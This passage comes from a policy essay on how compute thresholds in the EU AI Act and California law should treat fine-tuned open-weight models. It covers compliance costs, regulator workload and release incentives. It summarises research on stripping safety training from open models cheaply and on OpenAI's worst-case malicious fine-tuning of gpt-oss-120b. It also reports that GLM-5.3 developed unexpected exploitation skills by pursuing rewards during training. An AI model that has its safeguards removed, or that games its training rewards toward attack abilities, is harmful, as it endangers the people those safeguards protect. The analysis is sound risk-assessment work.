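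The one-third test is also becoming harder to meet as base models improve. If Alibaba trained all Qwen3 models on the same amount of text, someone fine-tuning one of any size would need about 12 trillion tokens to pass the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the amount of training text per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown about threefold each year since 2022. If that continues, a fine-tuner may run out of suitable text before money. Reinforcement learning is an exception, because the model generates its own text.

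### What compliance would cost

The cost to a fine-tuner depends on which duties apply. They are lightest for a small frontier developer in the United States and heaviest for the provider of a systemic-risk model in Europe.

The following illustrative figures assume staff time costs $100 an hour and a lawyer's time $500. Actual hours would vary widely.

| Task | Assumed effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|
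| Working out whether the law applies | 10 hours for a lawyer | $5,000 |
| Finding or estimating the compute | 4 hours for staff | $400 |
| Describing the model and the modification | 16 hours for staff, 2 for a lawyer | $2,600 |
| Copyright policy and data summary (Europe) | 24 hours for staff, 5 for a lawyer | $4,900 |
| Risk assessment and testing (systemic-risk models) | Three specialists for three months | $150,000 |

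The hospital-software company spent about $1,700 on compute for its day of training. On these assumptions, the American duties would cost it $8,000, nearly five times as much, and more than half of that would be spent determining whether it had any duties. If it also had to do the work Europe requires for a systemic-risk model, the total would be about $163,000, and three of its ten employees would spend a quarter of the year on testing.

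For a company that added a third to Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, the same $163,000 would be just over 1 percent of its $13 million computing bill. Compliance costs don't fall in proportion to the amount of training, so a rule that counts the base model's compute is hardest on those who changed the model least. The one-third test largely avoids this problem, but less so for small models. Someone who spent $83,000 on computing to pass the test with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B would spend about another $13,000, or 16 percent of that amount, on the four paperwork tasks.

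Some costs recur. A fine-tuner who publishes ten versions of a model may need legal advice only once but has to describe all ten. Incident reporting takes little time when nothing goes wrong, but someone still has to watch for incidents and be ready to report them.

### What a fine-tuner may not know about the base

A fine-tuner can describe its own training in detail but may know very little about the base model. Under strict cumulative counting, it needs to know at least how much compute was used to train the base model to find out whether the law applies.

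If the developer hasn't published the number of training tokens, the fine-tuner has to estimate it. Even the "confident" estimates from Epoch AI, which specialises in this work, may be wrong by a factor of three, far more than the 30 percent that the European Commission allows. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI sometimes works backwards from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A fine-tuner relying on that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the model was over the systemic-risk threshold.

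Training data is even harder to document. Longpre and colleagues found that 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 went to models whose developers disclosed whether their training data was available, but by 2025 only 39 percent did. Even with a complete copy of the weights, a fine-tuner can't work out which books or websites the original developer used, or whether the developer had permission to use them.

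Less information is available further down a chain. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had no model card, the page where a developer normally describes a model. The median card was about 240 words long. Fine-tuners tended to write shorter cards than the developers whose models they built on, and used templates and automatically generated text more often. The fourth fine-tuner in a chain might have to estimate the compute of a base model and three modifications from a few paragraphs, some of them automatically generated.

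A fine-tuner can still document its own modification despite these difficulties. But they are a good reason for the European rule that limits paperwork for ordinary models to the modification, and a reason to be cautious about requiring a small company to assess the whole of a systemic-risk model.

### The regulator's caseload

Regulators will have more models to deal with even if they ignore derivatives. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP (90 percent confidence intervals). Epoch AI's median forecast is that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its lower scenario and 80 in its higher one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

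Epoch's forecast does not count further-trained versions of a model separately. For example, it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Strict cumulative counting would add every trained derivative of an open base model to the regulator's list.

A rough calculation shows how large that addition could be. Of the 33 models above 10^25 on Epoch's mid-2025 list, four (about 12 percent) now have downloadable weights. If that share holds, the first forecast implies 12 to 37 open bases above 10^25 by the end of 2028. With families the size of Granite's, they would have roughly 1,800 to 5,400 derivatives. If five in eighteen of those involved training, that would be 500 to 1,500 trained derivatives. At 10^26, there would be 5 to 18 open bases and about 220 to 730 trained derivatives. So the claim that cumulative counting would cover thousands looks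 exaggerated at 10^25 today, but it could become true within two years.

Staffing needs would depend mostly on how long an official spends on each filing. An official who works 1,600 hours a year could review 1,500 short filings in less than a year at one hour each. If each filing needed two weeks of review, the same number would occupy 75 officials for a year. At a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, spending one hour on each derivative would take between 28 and 177 officials, and most of the filings would cover small models that few people use.

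A threshold that rose with the training compute of the largest models would keep the number of base models covered steadier. In the same 2025 forecast, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest one stays at about 15 a year. The number of derivatives could still grow, since a few popular open models among the largest might each have hundreds.

### Reducing the burden

Supporters of cumulative counting can reply that a filing could be short. It could list the base model, the type of modification and the number of tokens used, and leave out everything the base developer has already reported. Staff could complete it in about an hour, which at $100 an hour would cost much less than the $2,600 assumed above.

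Much of this could also be automated. Hugging Face already has a tag for which model a derivative came from, and labels for fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations. The training program counts the tokens it processes. A website could combine these into a notice when someone uploads a model, and the fine-tuner would only have to check it. This would work less well for companies that never publish their weights, and people can omit the tags or fill them in wrongly.

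The largest item in the American estimate is the $5,000 for working out whether the law applies. Automation wouldn't remove this cost, but an official list of base models, with their compute and legal class, could remove most of it. At a threshold of 10^25, the list would currently have four to six open models, and at 10^26 it would be empty. A fine-tuner who started from a model that wasn't on the list could count only its own compute, unless it was planning a very large run. Regulators would have to get the compute figures from the base developers, who already know them.

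Shorter forms help less when fine-tuners must test a model for dangerous abilities. A one-page notice wouldn't reduce three months of specialist work unless the law also required less testing. A regulator could let a fine-tuner rely on the base developer's results and repeat only the tests whose results the modification might change, but someone would first have to identify those tests.

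## What counting only new compute misses

A rule that counted only a fine-tuner's own compute would spare almost everyone in the estimates above. The main argument against such a rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Modifying a model can increase the risk it poses.
2. Some modifications that increase risk use little compute.
3. The base model's developer cannot foresee all of them.
4. So a rule that exempts modifications with little compute leaves some increases in risk unexamined.

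"Little compute" can mean less than a legal threshold, which still allows training runs costing tens of millions of dollars, or it can mean an amount that an individual could afford. Cumulative counting helps somewhat with the expensive runs but very little with the cheap ones.

Few people dispute that fine-tuning can make a model riskier. Williams and colleagues note that a fine-tuner can do this by making the model more capable or by weakening its safety features, and can do either by accident. For example, a company that improves a model's programming ability for commercial reasons may also make it better at breaking into computers. The main disagreement is over how much compute such changes take.

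### Large modifications below the threshold

In 2024, many people thought fine-tuning used too little compute and changed models too little to need oversight. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a general belief that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. In the three families of fine-tuned models they compared, fine-tuning used less than 10 percent of training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy writers at Google DeepMind, puts pretraining at 90 to 99 percent of training compute at the time the EU was drafting the AI Act.

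Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems has since changed those proportions. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, this training took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining and raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10 to 71 percent. For OpenAI's o1, it probably took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o, the likely base model, though Epoch AI is not certain that GPT-4o was the base. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77 percent and GPT-4o scored 48, but part of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering.

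| Model or group | Later training as a share of the base's compute |
|---|---|
| Typical fine-tuning in Heim and Koessler's 2024 survey | 1% |
| o1 | Probably under 10% |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | 20% |
| Composer 2 | 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | 570% |

The two Composer figures show that later training is not always negligible. They include continued pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, and they come from one company that specialises in programming, so they do not indicate how much compute OpenAI or Anthropic uses for later training.

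More training on the same base also kept raising scores. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 percent on the harder version of the company's internal test, compared with 52.2 for Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2 had barely improved on its base, the score rose from 73.7 to 79.8.

There is also some evidence that fine-tuning does more than adjust existing abilities. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that reinforcement learning raised both the model's average score and its best result over several attempts. If the training had only made the model more consistent, only the average would have risen. In another experiment in the report, three versions of a smaller Qwen model received different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower prediction error after continued pretraining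 did better in reinforcement learning, so the link between compute and ability that justifies thresholds seems to extend to large modifications.

It is unclear how far the share will rise. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. That pace could not last, because if reasoning training starts at 10 percent of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal and a second brings reasoning training to ten times pretraining. After that, the developer's whole compute budget would have to grow at the same rate as reasoning training.

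Two studies differ on how best to divide a training budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits curves to models of several sizes and finds that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total budget grows. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining always keeps the largest share, and the share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls. Neither result is based on a frontier developer's actual spending. The analytical model also implies that the better the pretraining, the more of the remaining budget should go to reinforcement learning, which gives someone who downloads a strong open base model good reason to do a lot of it.

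Few organisations can afford to make very large modifications to a model. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares complete frontier post-training to pretraining in early 2023, because post-training's resource needs are putting it out of reach of most researchers. A rule aimed at very large modifications would therefore fall mainly on well-funded companies.

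Counting only new compute against a threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt nearly all fine-tuned open models. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a fine-tuner could spend just under $100 million without reaching the threshold. A fine-tuner starting from gpt-oss-120b could add about twenty times the compute OpenAI used to train it. Composer 2.5's added training compute is between a sixth and a third of the threshold, depending on which estimate of its base is right.

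Even the entire training of a leading model can now fit under 10^26. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, below that threshold. The compute counted includes post-training, according to a Twitter clarification relayed in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

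Starting from an existing model can also reduce the new compute a developer needs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it saves 20 to 76 percent. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP from scratch might then need only 2.9 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP of new training. That is below the American threshold if the law doesn't count the compute used to train the base model.

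Cumulative counting narrows this gap by the compute used to train the base model. The largest open model in Epoch AI's data, Llama 3.1 405B, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company building on it would pass 10^26 after adding 6.2 × 10^25, at a cost of $62 million instead of the $100 million needed under incremental counting. That difference is modest, and it is smaller for every other open base on the list. The choice of rule matters much more at a threshold of 10^25, which someone building on gpt-oss-120b would pass after spending about $5 million under cumulative counting and $10 million under incremental counting.

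### GLM-5.3

The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, according to Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026). It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released less than two months earlier. In its documentation page and model card, both titled *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to post-training. The model card gives these scores.

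| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Command-line work | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many fields | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| CyberGym | Find vulnerabilities in source code | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Exploit real vulnerabilities | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym | Complete exploitation tasks within six hours | 39 tasks | 130 tasks |

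The model's cybersecurity gains were largest in the later stages of an attack. Z.ai had added training tasks on finding vulnerabilities and expected the model to get better at that. It did not expect the ability to develop so quickly, or the model to start planning complete multi-stage attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes this to the model pursuing whatever rewards were available for exploiting flaws.

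Z.ai acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" in its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, and described a staged release in which selected security partners tried the model first. It then published the weights, and Hugging Face now lists three fine-tunes and 37 quantizations of them.

Here the original developer made the modification, so Europe's one-third test would not apply. An outsider could in principle have done the same to GLM-5.2, but it would have needed suitable training tasks as well as chips. Z.ai reports that much of the difficulty now lies in building realistic tasks with reliable automatic scoring, some of which represent several days of an engineer's work. Outsiders may be able to buy such tasks, since Interconnects describes a growing trade in them between American data companies and Chinese developers.

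Z.ai gives no compute figure for the extra training, so GLM-5.3 is evidence that further training can greatly increase risk, but not that it can do so with little compute. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model uses 40 billion parameters per token, and the technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes pretraining that began with 27 trillion tokens. From these figures, the 6PD formula gives a rough estimate of 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model, which may be too low if GLM-5.2's base had more training than the original GLM-5. The table assumes that another company did the extra training instead of Z.ai, using three invented amounts of compute.

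| Added training as a share of the base | Added FLOP | Total | Added over a third of the base? | Total over 10^25? | Added alone over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 × 10^23 | 7.1 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| 40% | 2.6 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| 100% | 6.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

The answer under incremental counting is no in every row. But if the added training used only 10 percent as much compute as the base model's training, the answer under cumulative counting is also no, and the model would have doubled its exploitation score without coming under the systemic-risk rules on compute alone.

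### Cheap modifications

In the best-known study of cheap improvements, Davidson and co-authors (2023) surveyed techniques for improving a model that has already been trained. Many of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, typically for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. The models they studied are long out of date, so those multiples may not apply to current ones.

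Several of these techniques, such as better prompts and access to tools, involve no training, so the modification's compute is zero under any counting rule. Letting a model do more work on each question also requires no training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute to answer a question can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. But this does not work everywhere. OpenAI had many copies of a model vote on multiple-choice biology questions and found no improvement.

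Distillation can also take little new compute. According to Epoch AI, an early example, the small language model DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute.

Weakening a model's safeguards can cost even less, because the model already has the ability and only has to stop refusing. Williams and colleagues cite 2023 research that removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at low cost. They also cite a study that found fine-tuning can compromise safety even when the user doesn't intend it. The hospital-software company could therefore make its model less safe during its day of training on medical text without noticing.

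### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) gave a near-final version further reinforcement learning. They made one version that would comply with unsafe requests, trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, and compared them with three open models and with o3, OpenAI's closed model.

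With its safeguards almost completely removed, the modified model refused close to 0 percent of unsafe requests, and its scores on general tests, such as graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same.

The modified model scored substantially higher than the released one on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one beat the experts' baseline of about 20 percent. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In tests by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

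Training the model on 264 security challenges hardly improved its hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, which required chaining several steps together, every model the researchers tested scored zero without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded the modified versions did not reach "High", the company's label for models that could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. This supports the second premise for safeguards but only partly for capabilities. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, although it used its best training methods and published results that reflected poorly on its safeguards.

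Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a compute budget in the millions of dollars, which at $1 per 10^18 operations buys between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, or between a fifth and twice the training compute of gpt-oss-120b. An attacker at the bottom of this range passes neither the one-third test nor a cumulative threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while one at the top passes both. No attacker in this range passes an incremental threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Because the study assumed such a large budget, its capability results provide little evidence about what someone could do with a few hundred dollars.

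The hacking result may also be out of date. Most of the model's failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too soon. More training on long programming tasks could reduce these failures, and Z.ai scaled up that kind of training a year later. GLM-5.3 differs from gpt-oss-120b in its base, its data and probably the amount of compute, so comparing the two models cannot show which of these differences mattered.

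### What a base developer can foresee

The third premise is true as stated: Z.ai failed to predict even the results of its own modification.

But a base developer needs only a reasonable estimate of how dangerous the worst modification would be, not a prediction of each one. OpenAI tried to get that estimate with its test. If OpenAI's specialists, with better tools than most attackers, could not push the model past a given level of danger, less skilled people probably could not either.

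An estimate of this kind becomes outdated because the weights stay available while data, methods and budgets improve. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons they may have underestimated the danger even in 2025. Their training sets were small, their software tools were basic, and they did not try adding back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also warn that a series of releases could add a lot of risk even if each one adds only a little. So the premise holds only in a weaker form. A base developer can examine the foreseeable modifications at release, but someone else may have to examine the ones that become possible later.

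### Whether cumulative counting would help

Under cumulative counting, when a modification uses little compute, the base model's training compute alone determines whether the result exceeds the threshold, whether the change is dangerous or harmless. Every light fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B is over 10^25 FLOP, whether it teaches the model medical vocabulary or removes its safeguards, while every light fine-tune of gpt-oss-120b is under, including the version that no longer refuses requests.

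The result also fits current risks poorly. GLM-5.3 is far more useful to an attacker than any of the four open models from 2024 with compute estimates above 10^25, but its base model falls below the threshold on the rough estimate given earlier.

Critics can add that malicious people will not file reports. Someone who strips a model's safeguards to attack a hospital has already decided to break more serious laws, and can do the work privately on rented chips. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. A reporting rule might still have some effect on people who publish such versions openly, since a website could remove one whose maker had not filed, but it would take only one person to upload a copy elsewhere.

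The critics are right about determined attackers, so the case for cumulative counting has to rest on legitimate companies, which follow rules but can raise risks without meaning to. If a firm trained an open model heavily on programming, the model might develop the same unexpected skill at exploitation as GLM-5.3, and a duty to test before release would give the firm a chance to find out. The same duty could reveal that the hospital-software company's model had lost some of its safeguards. These accidents are worth preventing because many more people are likely to use a company's product than an anonymous upload.

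This is a good argument for testing, but it supports cumulative counting only where the law bases a testing requirement on total compute. Europe does this for providers of systemic-risk models. California does not require test results from small frontier developers, so bringing the hospital-software company under the law would make it write a document but would not produce new information about safety.

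The amount of testing also has to suit the change. Checking whether a tuned model still refuses the requests its base refused is a small job, while a full assessment of systemic risks could take months. Frequent updates make this harder. Cursor keeps training Composer on its customers' interactions and releases an improved version several times a day. If each version counted as a new model above the threshold, no company could fully assess one before the next was due. But if only the compute in each update counted, no version would ever need assessing, however much the model had changed over a year.

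## Base-model developers and the decision to release weights

If a counting rule exempts fine-tuners, a legislature can ask the base model's developer to anticipate what fine-tuners will do, or it can leave no one responsible for the risk they add. SB 53 comes close to the second option, because on its most natural reading it exempts nearly all fine-tuners and does not require base developers to plan for what fine-tuners do. The European Commission shifts responsibility for very large changes to systemic-risk models away from base developers, partly because they could not have foreseen such changes. This implies that they should foresee smaller ones.

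Anticipating modifications is harder for a developer that publishes its weights, because it has to do nearly everything before release and can't recall the weights if its tests missed something.

If the law covers fine-tuners instead, the base developer still has work to do, because fine-tuners need its compute figure, test results and some account of its training data. They may have no right to this information. In Europe, the developer of an ordinary open-source model does not have to prepare documentation for the companies that build on it.

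Fine-tuners can also avoid the problem by choosing a different base. On the earlier estimates, strict cumulative counting would cost each one about $8,000 under American duties or $163,000 under Europe's systemic-risk duties. A model family the size of Granite's has about 40 trained derivatives, so the totals would be $320,000 and $6.5 million. The American total is trivial compared with the $100 million it takes to train a base model at 10^26 FLOP, but the European total is large compared with the $10 million it takes to reach 10^25. Most fine-tuners wouldn't pay $163,000. They would start from a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead, and the developer of the larger model would lose the users it had published the weights to attract.

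### Regulating fine-tuners, base developers or neither

Williams and colleagues, writing mainly about the EU and the UK, compare three approaches, which policymakers could combine.

Regulating fine-tuners directly lets the authorities act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the base developer. It also makes legal obligations clear to well-meaning companies, and regulators could identify fine-tuners with even a simple register. The main drawback is that fine-tuners are numerous and varied. Some small firms would leave the market, and others would ignore the law, reasonably guessing that nobody would check. The quality of safety work might also fall, since there may not be enough specialists to write and review a detailed safety argument for every modified model.

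Regulating base developers limits the law to a small group of well-funded companies, many of which already take some of the necessary precautions. But it gives the authorities no direct way to stop a fine-tuner. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. And a developer that is held responsible for other people's modifications may forbid harmless ones, or keep its customers' records for longer than the customers would like.

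Williams and colleagues note that many of the possible duties would be impractical for open models. Sorting their examples by whether the developer could still carry them out after others download the weights shows how much control the developer loses.

| Precaution | Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Fine-tuning after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Test likely modifications before release | Possible | Possible |
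| Leave a safety margin for improvements by others | Possible | Possible |
| Tell fine-tuners which changes are risky | Possible | Possible |
| Screen customers before they fine-tune | Possible | Impractical if anyone can download |
| Watch for dangerous training data | Possible | Impossible |
| Block training above, say, 10 percent of the original compute | Possible | Impossible |
| Enforce a ban on certain modifications | By withdrawing access | Only by finding and suing the fine-tuner |

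A law that gave developers the same responsibility whether or not they publish weights would therefore be harder on those that do. That may be justified, because people can use published weights to cause harm that the developer cannot stop. But it would still discourage open release, even if the law never mentioned open models.

Policymakers could also avoid new regulation and rely on guidance and tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by someone's carelessness. Tort law does not need a list of risks written in advance, and it penalises only harm that has happened. It may suit specialised fine-tuners particularly well, because it is easier to foresee how a medical model could hurt someone than how a general one could. However, an injured patient would struggle to prove which company was careless, or that the modification caused the injury. Guidance is quicker to produce, and courts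 might consult it when deciding what reasonable care requires, but nobody has to follow it.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for everyone. They say any law on base developers should then require those developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments, and fine-tuners should have duties only if the evidence shows that these measures are not enough. In 2025, verifiable cases of harm from modified models were still "surprisingly scarce", though harm is hard to trace to a modification.

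They also sketch possible rules for fine-tuners. The rules would apply only if the law already regulated the base model. A fine-tuner would then be covered if it had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had another reason to think the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Using a lot of compute would be one such reason, perhaps starting at 10 percent of the threshold for base models. A covered fine-tuner would have to register, then show that the risk was still acceptable or that it had addressed the risk.

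This approach handles small modifications better than any of the compute counts. It covers someone who strips the safeguards from Llama 3.1 405B, however little compute that takes, but not someone who teaches the same model medical vocabulary. Its weakness is that the base model must itself reach the threshold. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Composer 2 would not be covered because Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold on both estimates, even though Cursor's training took the total past it. Williams and colleagues accept that a weaker model could in theory become dangerous if heavily improved, but they want these duties to reinforce the existing rules, not extend them to new models.

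*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of openness and would have developers choose among them before release, based on a rigorous risk assessment. Fine-tuners would not have to file anything, but the quality of that choice would depend on how well the developer guessed what fine-tuners could do with the model.

### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024, California came close to making base-model developers responsible for derivatives as well as for their own models. Much of the opposition to the bill, SB 1047, was about the responsibility for derivatives.

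In a June 2024 letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, Meta argued that a company cannot control what others do with a model it has published, and that holding it responsible for their actions would discourage open release. Y Combinator, which funds startups, sent a letter supported by many founders. They wanted the law to target people who misuse models instead of people who build them, and they feared that the bill's shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch", would amount to a ban on open-source AI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned on similar grounds. If large companies stopped publishing weights, startups would lose models they could not afford to train themselves.

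Mozilla, Hugging Face and the non-profit research group EleutherAI also warned of harm to open-source development in a joint letter sent in August. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that academic research depends on open models.

Wiener amended the bill several times. He limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer still controlled, which removed the objection that nobody can switch off a downloaded model. He also set an amount of fine-tuning compute at which the base developer stopped being responsible for a modified version, first a quarter of the original compute and later a fixed amount. The August amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care.

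In a public reply to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener denied that the bill banned open release and pointed out that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Supporters added that people could already sue a developer whose carelessness had injured them. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the bill a bare minimum.

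The shutdown objection was strong against the early text but weak after the amendments, which did not resolve Meta's objection. Exempting fine-tuners below $10 million reassured startups, but Meta did not want to be responsible for the work of those same fine-tuners. How much this responsibility would have deterred a company from releasing weights depends on what courts would have accepted as reasonable care. If a worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss-120b had been enough, a company that could afford $100 million of training could have afforded the test. If courts had judged the developer with hindsight, after someone found a modification the test had missed, publishing the weights would have looked much riskier.

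Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so the predictions about its effect on open release were never tested. His main stated objection was that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could miss dangerous smaller ones. Two years later, Epoch AI's data still contains no open-weight model above 10^26 FLOP. If Newsom had signed the bill, opponents would probably have blamed it for the absence of such models.

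### Keeping a model below the threshold

A developer might train a smaller open model than it otherwise would, so that neither it nor its users have to deal with the rules. Cumulative counting strengthens this incentive. Under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer that wants its users to be able to add 20 percent more compute without crossing it has to stop at 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the law counts only each party's own compute, the developer can train up to 10^25 FLOP itself.

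Release patterns since 2024 weakly suggest that developers are keeping open models below 10^25 FLOP. All four open models with estimates above that threshold date from before Europe's duties began, and many well-known later ones are below it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's central estimate is only 3 percent below the threshold, but it is too uncertain to show that DeepSeek was trying to stay under it. Kimi K3 probably passed 10^25 FLOP, which suggests that Moonshot, at least, was not treating the threshold as a limit.

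The smaller totals have simpler explanations. Mixture-of-experts designs need less training compute and cost less to run. Chinese developers are also short of chips. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that leading Chinese AI founders think this shortage has put the country about two years behind the United States. No leading open developer appears to have named a compute threshold as its reason for a model's size. Even if one did, it might be trying to avoid its own duties as the provider of a systemic-risk model, which would apply however the law treated derivatives.

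### Restricting modification through the licence

A licence can forbid dangerous modifications or require fine-tuners to ask permission. It does not stop people who ignore it, but a developer with a duty of reasonable care might hope that a court would count the licence as a precaution.

Most restrictions in recent licences seem to protect revenue. Moonshot's extra conditions for Kimi K3 depend on a company's revenue, regardless of the modification, and xAI's limits on training with Grok 2 protect the company from competitors. But Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use or modification, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

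Meta is the clearest example of a developer restricting a licence because of regulation. In July 2024 it announced that it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still denied rights in its multimodal models to people and companies based there. The restrictions were not about derivatives. Meta told the news site Axios that its difficulty was with data-protection law and its use of Europeans' data for training, not with the AI Act.

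Excluding a region can change who is responsible for a derivative. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider, regardless of the one-third test. If the hospital-software company did this with its 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP base model, it could breach the licence and have systemic-risk duties for the entire model after one day of training.

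Restrictive terms can also lose the developer Europe's open-source exemption, which requires freedom to modify the model. They are also hard to enforce. Even the technology companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open models, concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

### Keeping weights closed

Developers who have recently held back weights, or warned that they might, have mostly cited safety. OpenAI postponed its open model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, then released it as gpt-oss the following month. Mark Zuckerberg wrote the same summer that Meta would need to be careful about what it open sourced, because more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to security partners before publishing it. Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold weights, since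 they can charge for every use of their best model if they keep it closed.

If anything, American regulation has favored publishing weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May, put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but not on published weights. The department's reason, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the benefits of publishing "currently outweigh the risks". CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this exemption gave developers in countries subject to the controls a reason to publish their models.

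Something similar happened in June 2026, when the department required a licence for any foreigner to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare describes these launches as deliberate responses to American policy.

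These are rare cases of developers using regulation to promote a release. Regulation can explain the marketing and perhaps the release date, but Z.ai must have begun training GLM-5.2 long before the order. The model also had obvious commercial appeal. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, it came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price.

The White House gave open models another advantage in August 2026. Under its new framework for testing advanced models before release, only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would go to the government for review, according to people familiar with the framework cited in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports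 the exemption. Open models could face review later if their abilities improve sharply, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026).

The exemption does not settle how to count a derivative's compute, because the reported test depends on abilities and on whether the weights are public, not on FLOP. A closed model that an American company had built on someone else's open base could apparently need review, while the same model with public weights would not. The full text may include a rule on derivatives, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had not published the text by September and had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings. The incentive to release weights is probably weak, because the review is voluntary and the companies it mainly concerns earn their money from closed models.

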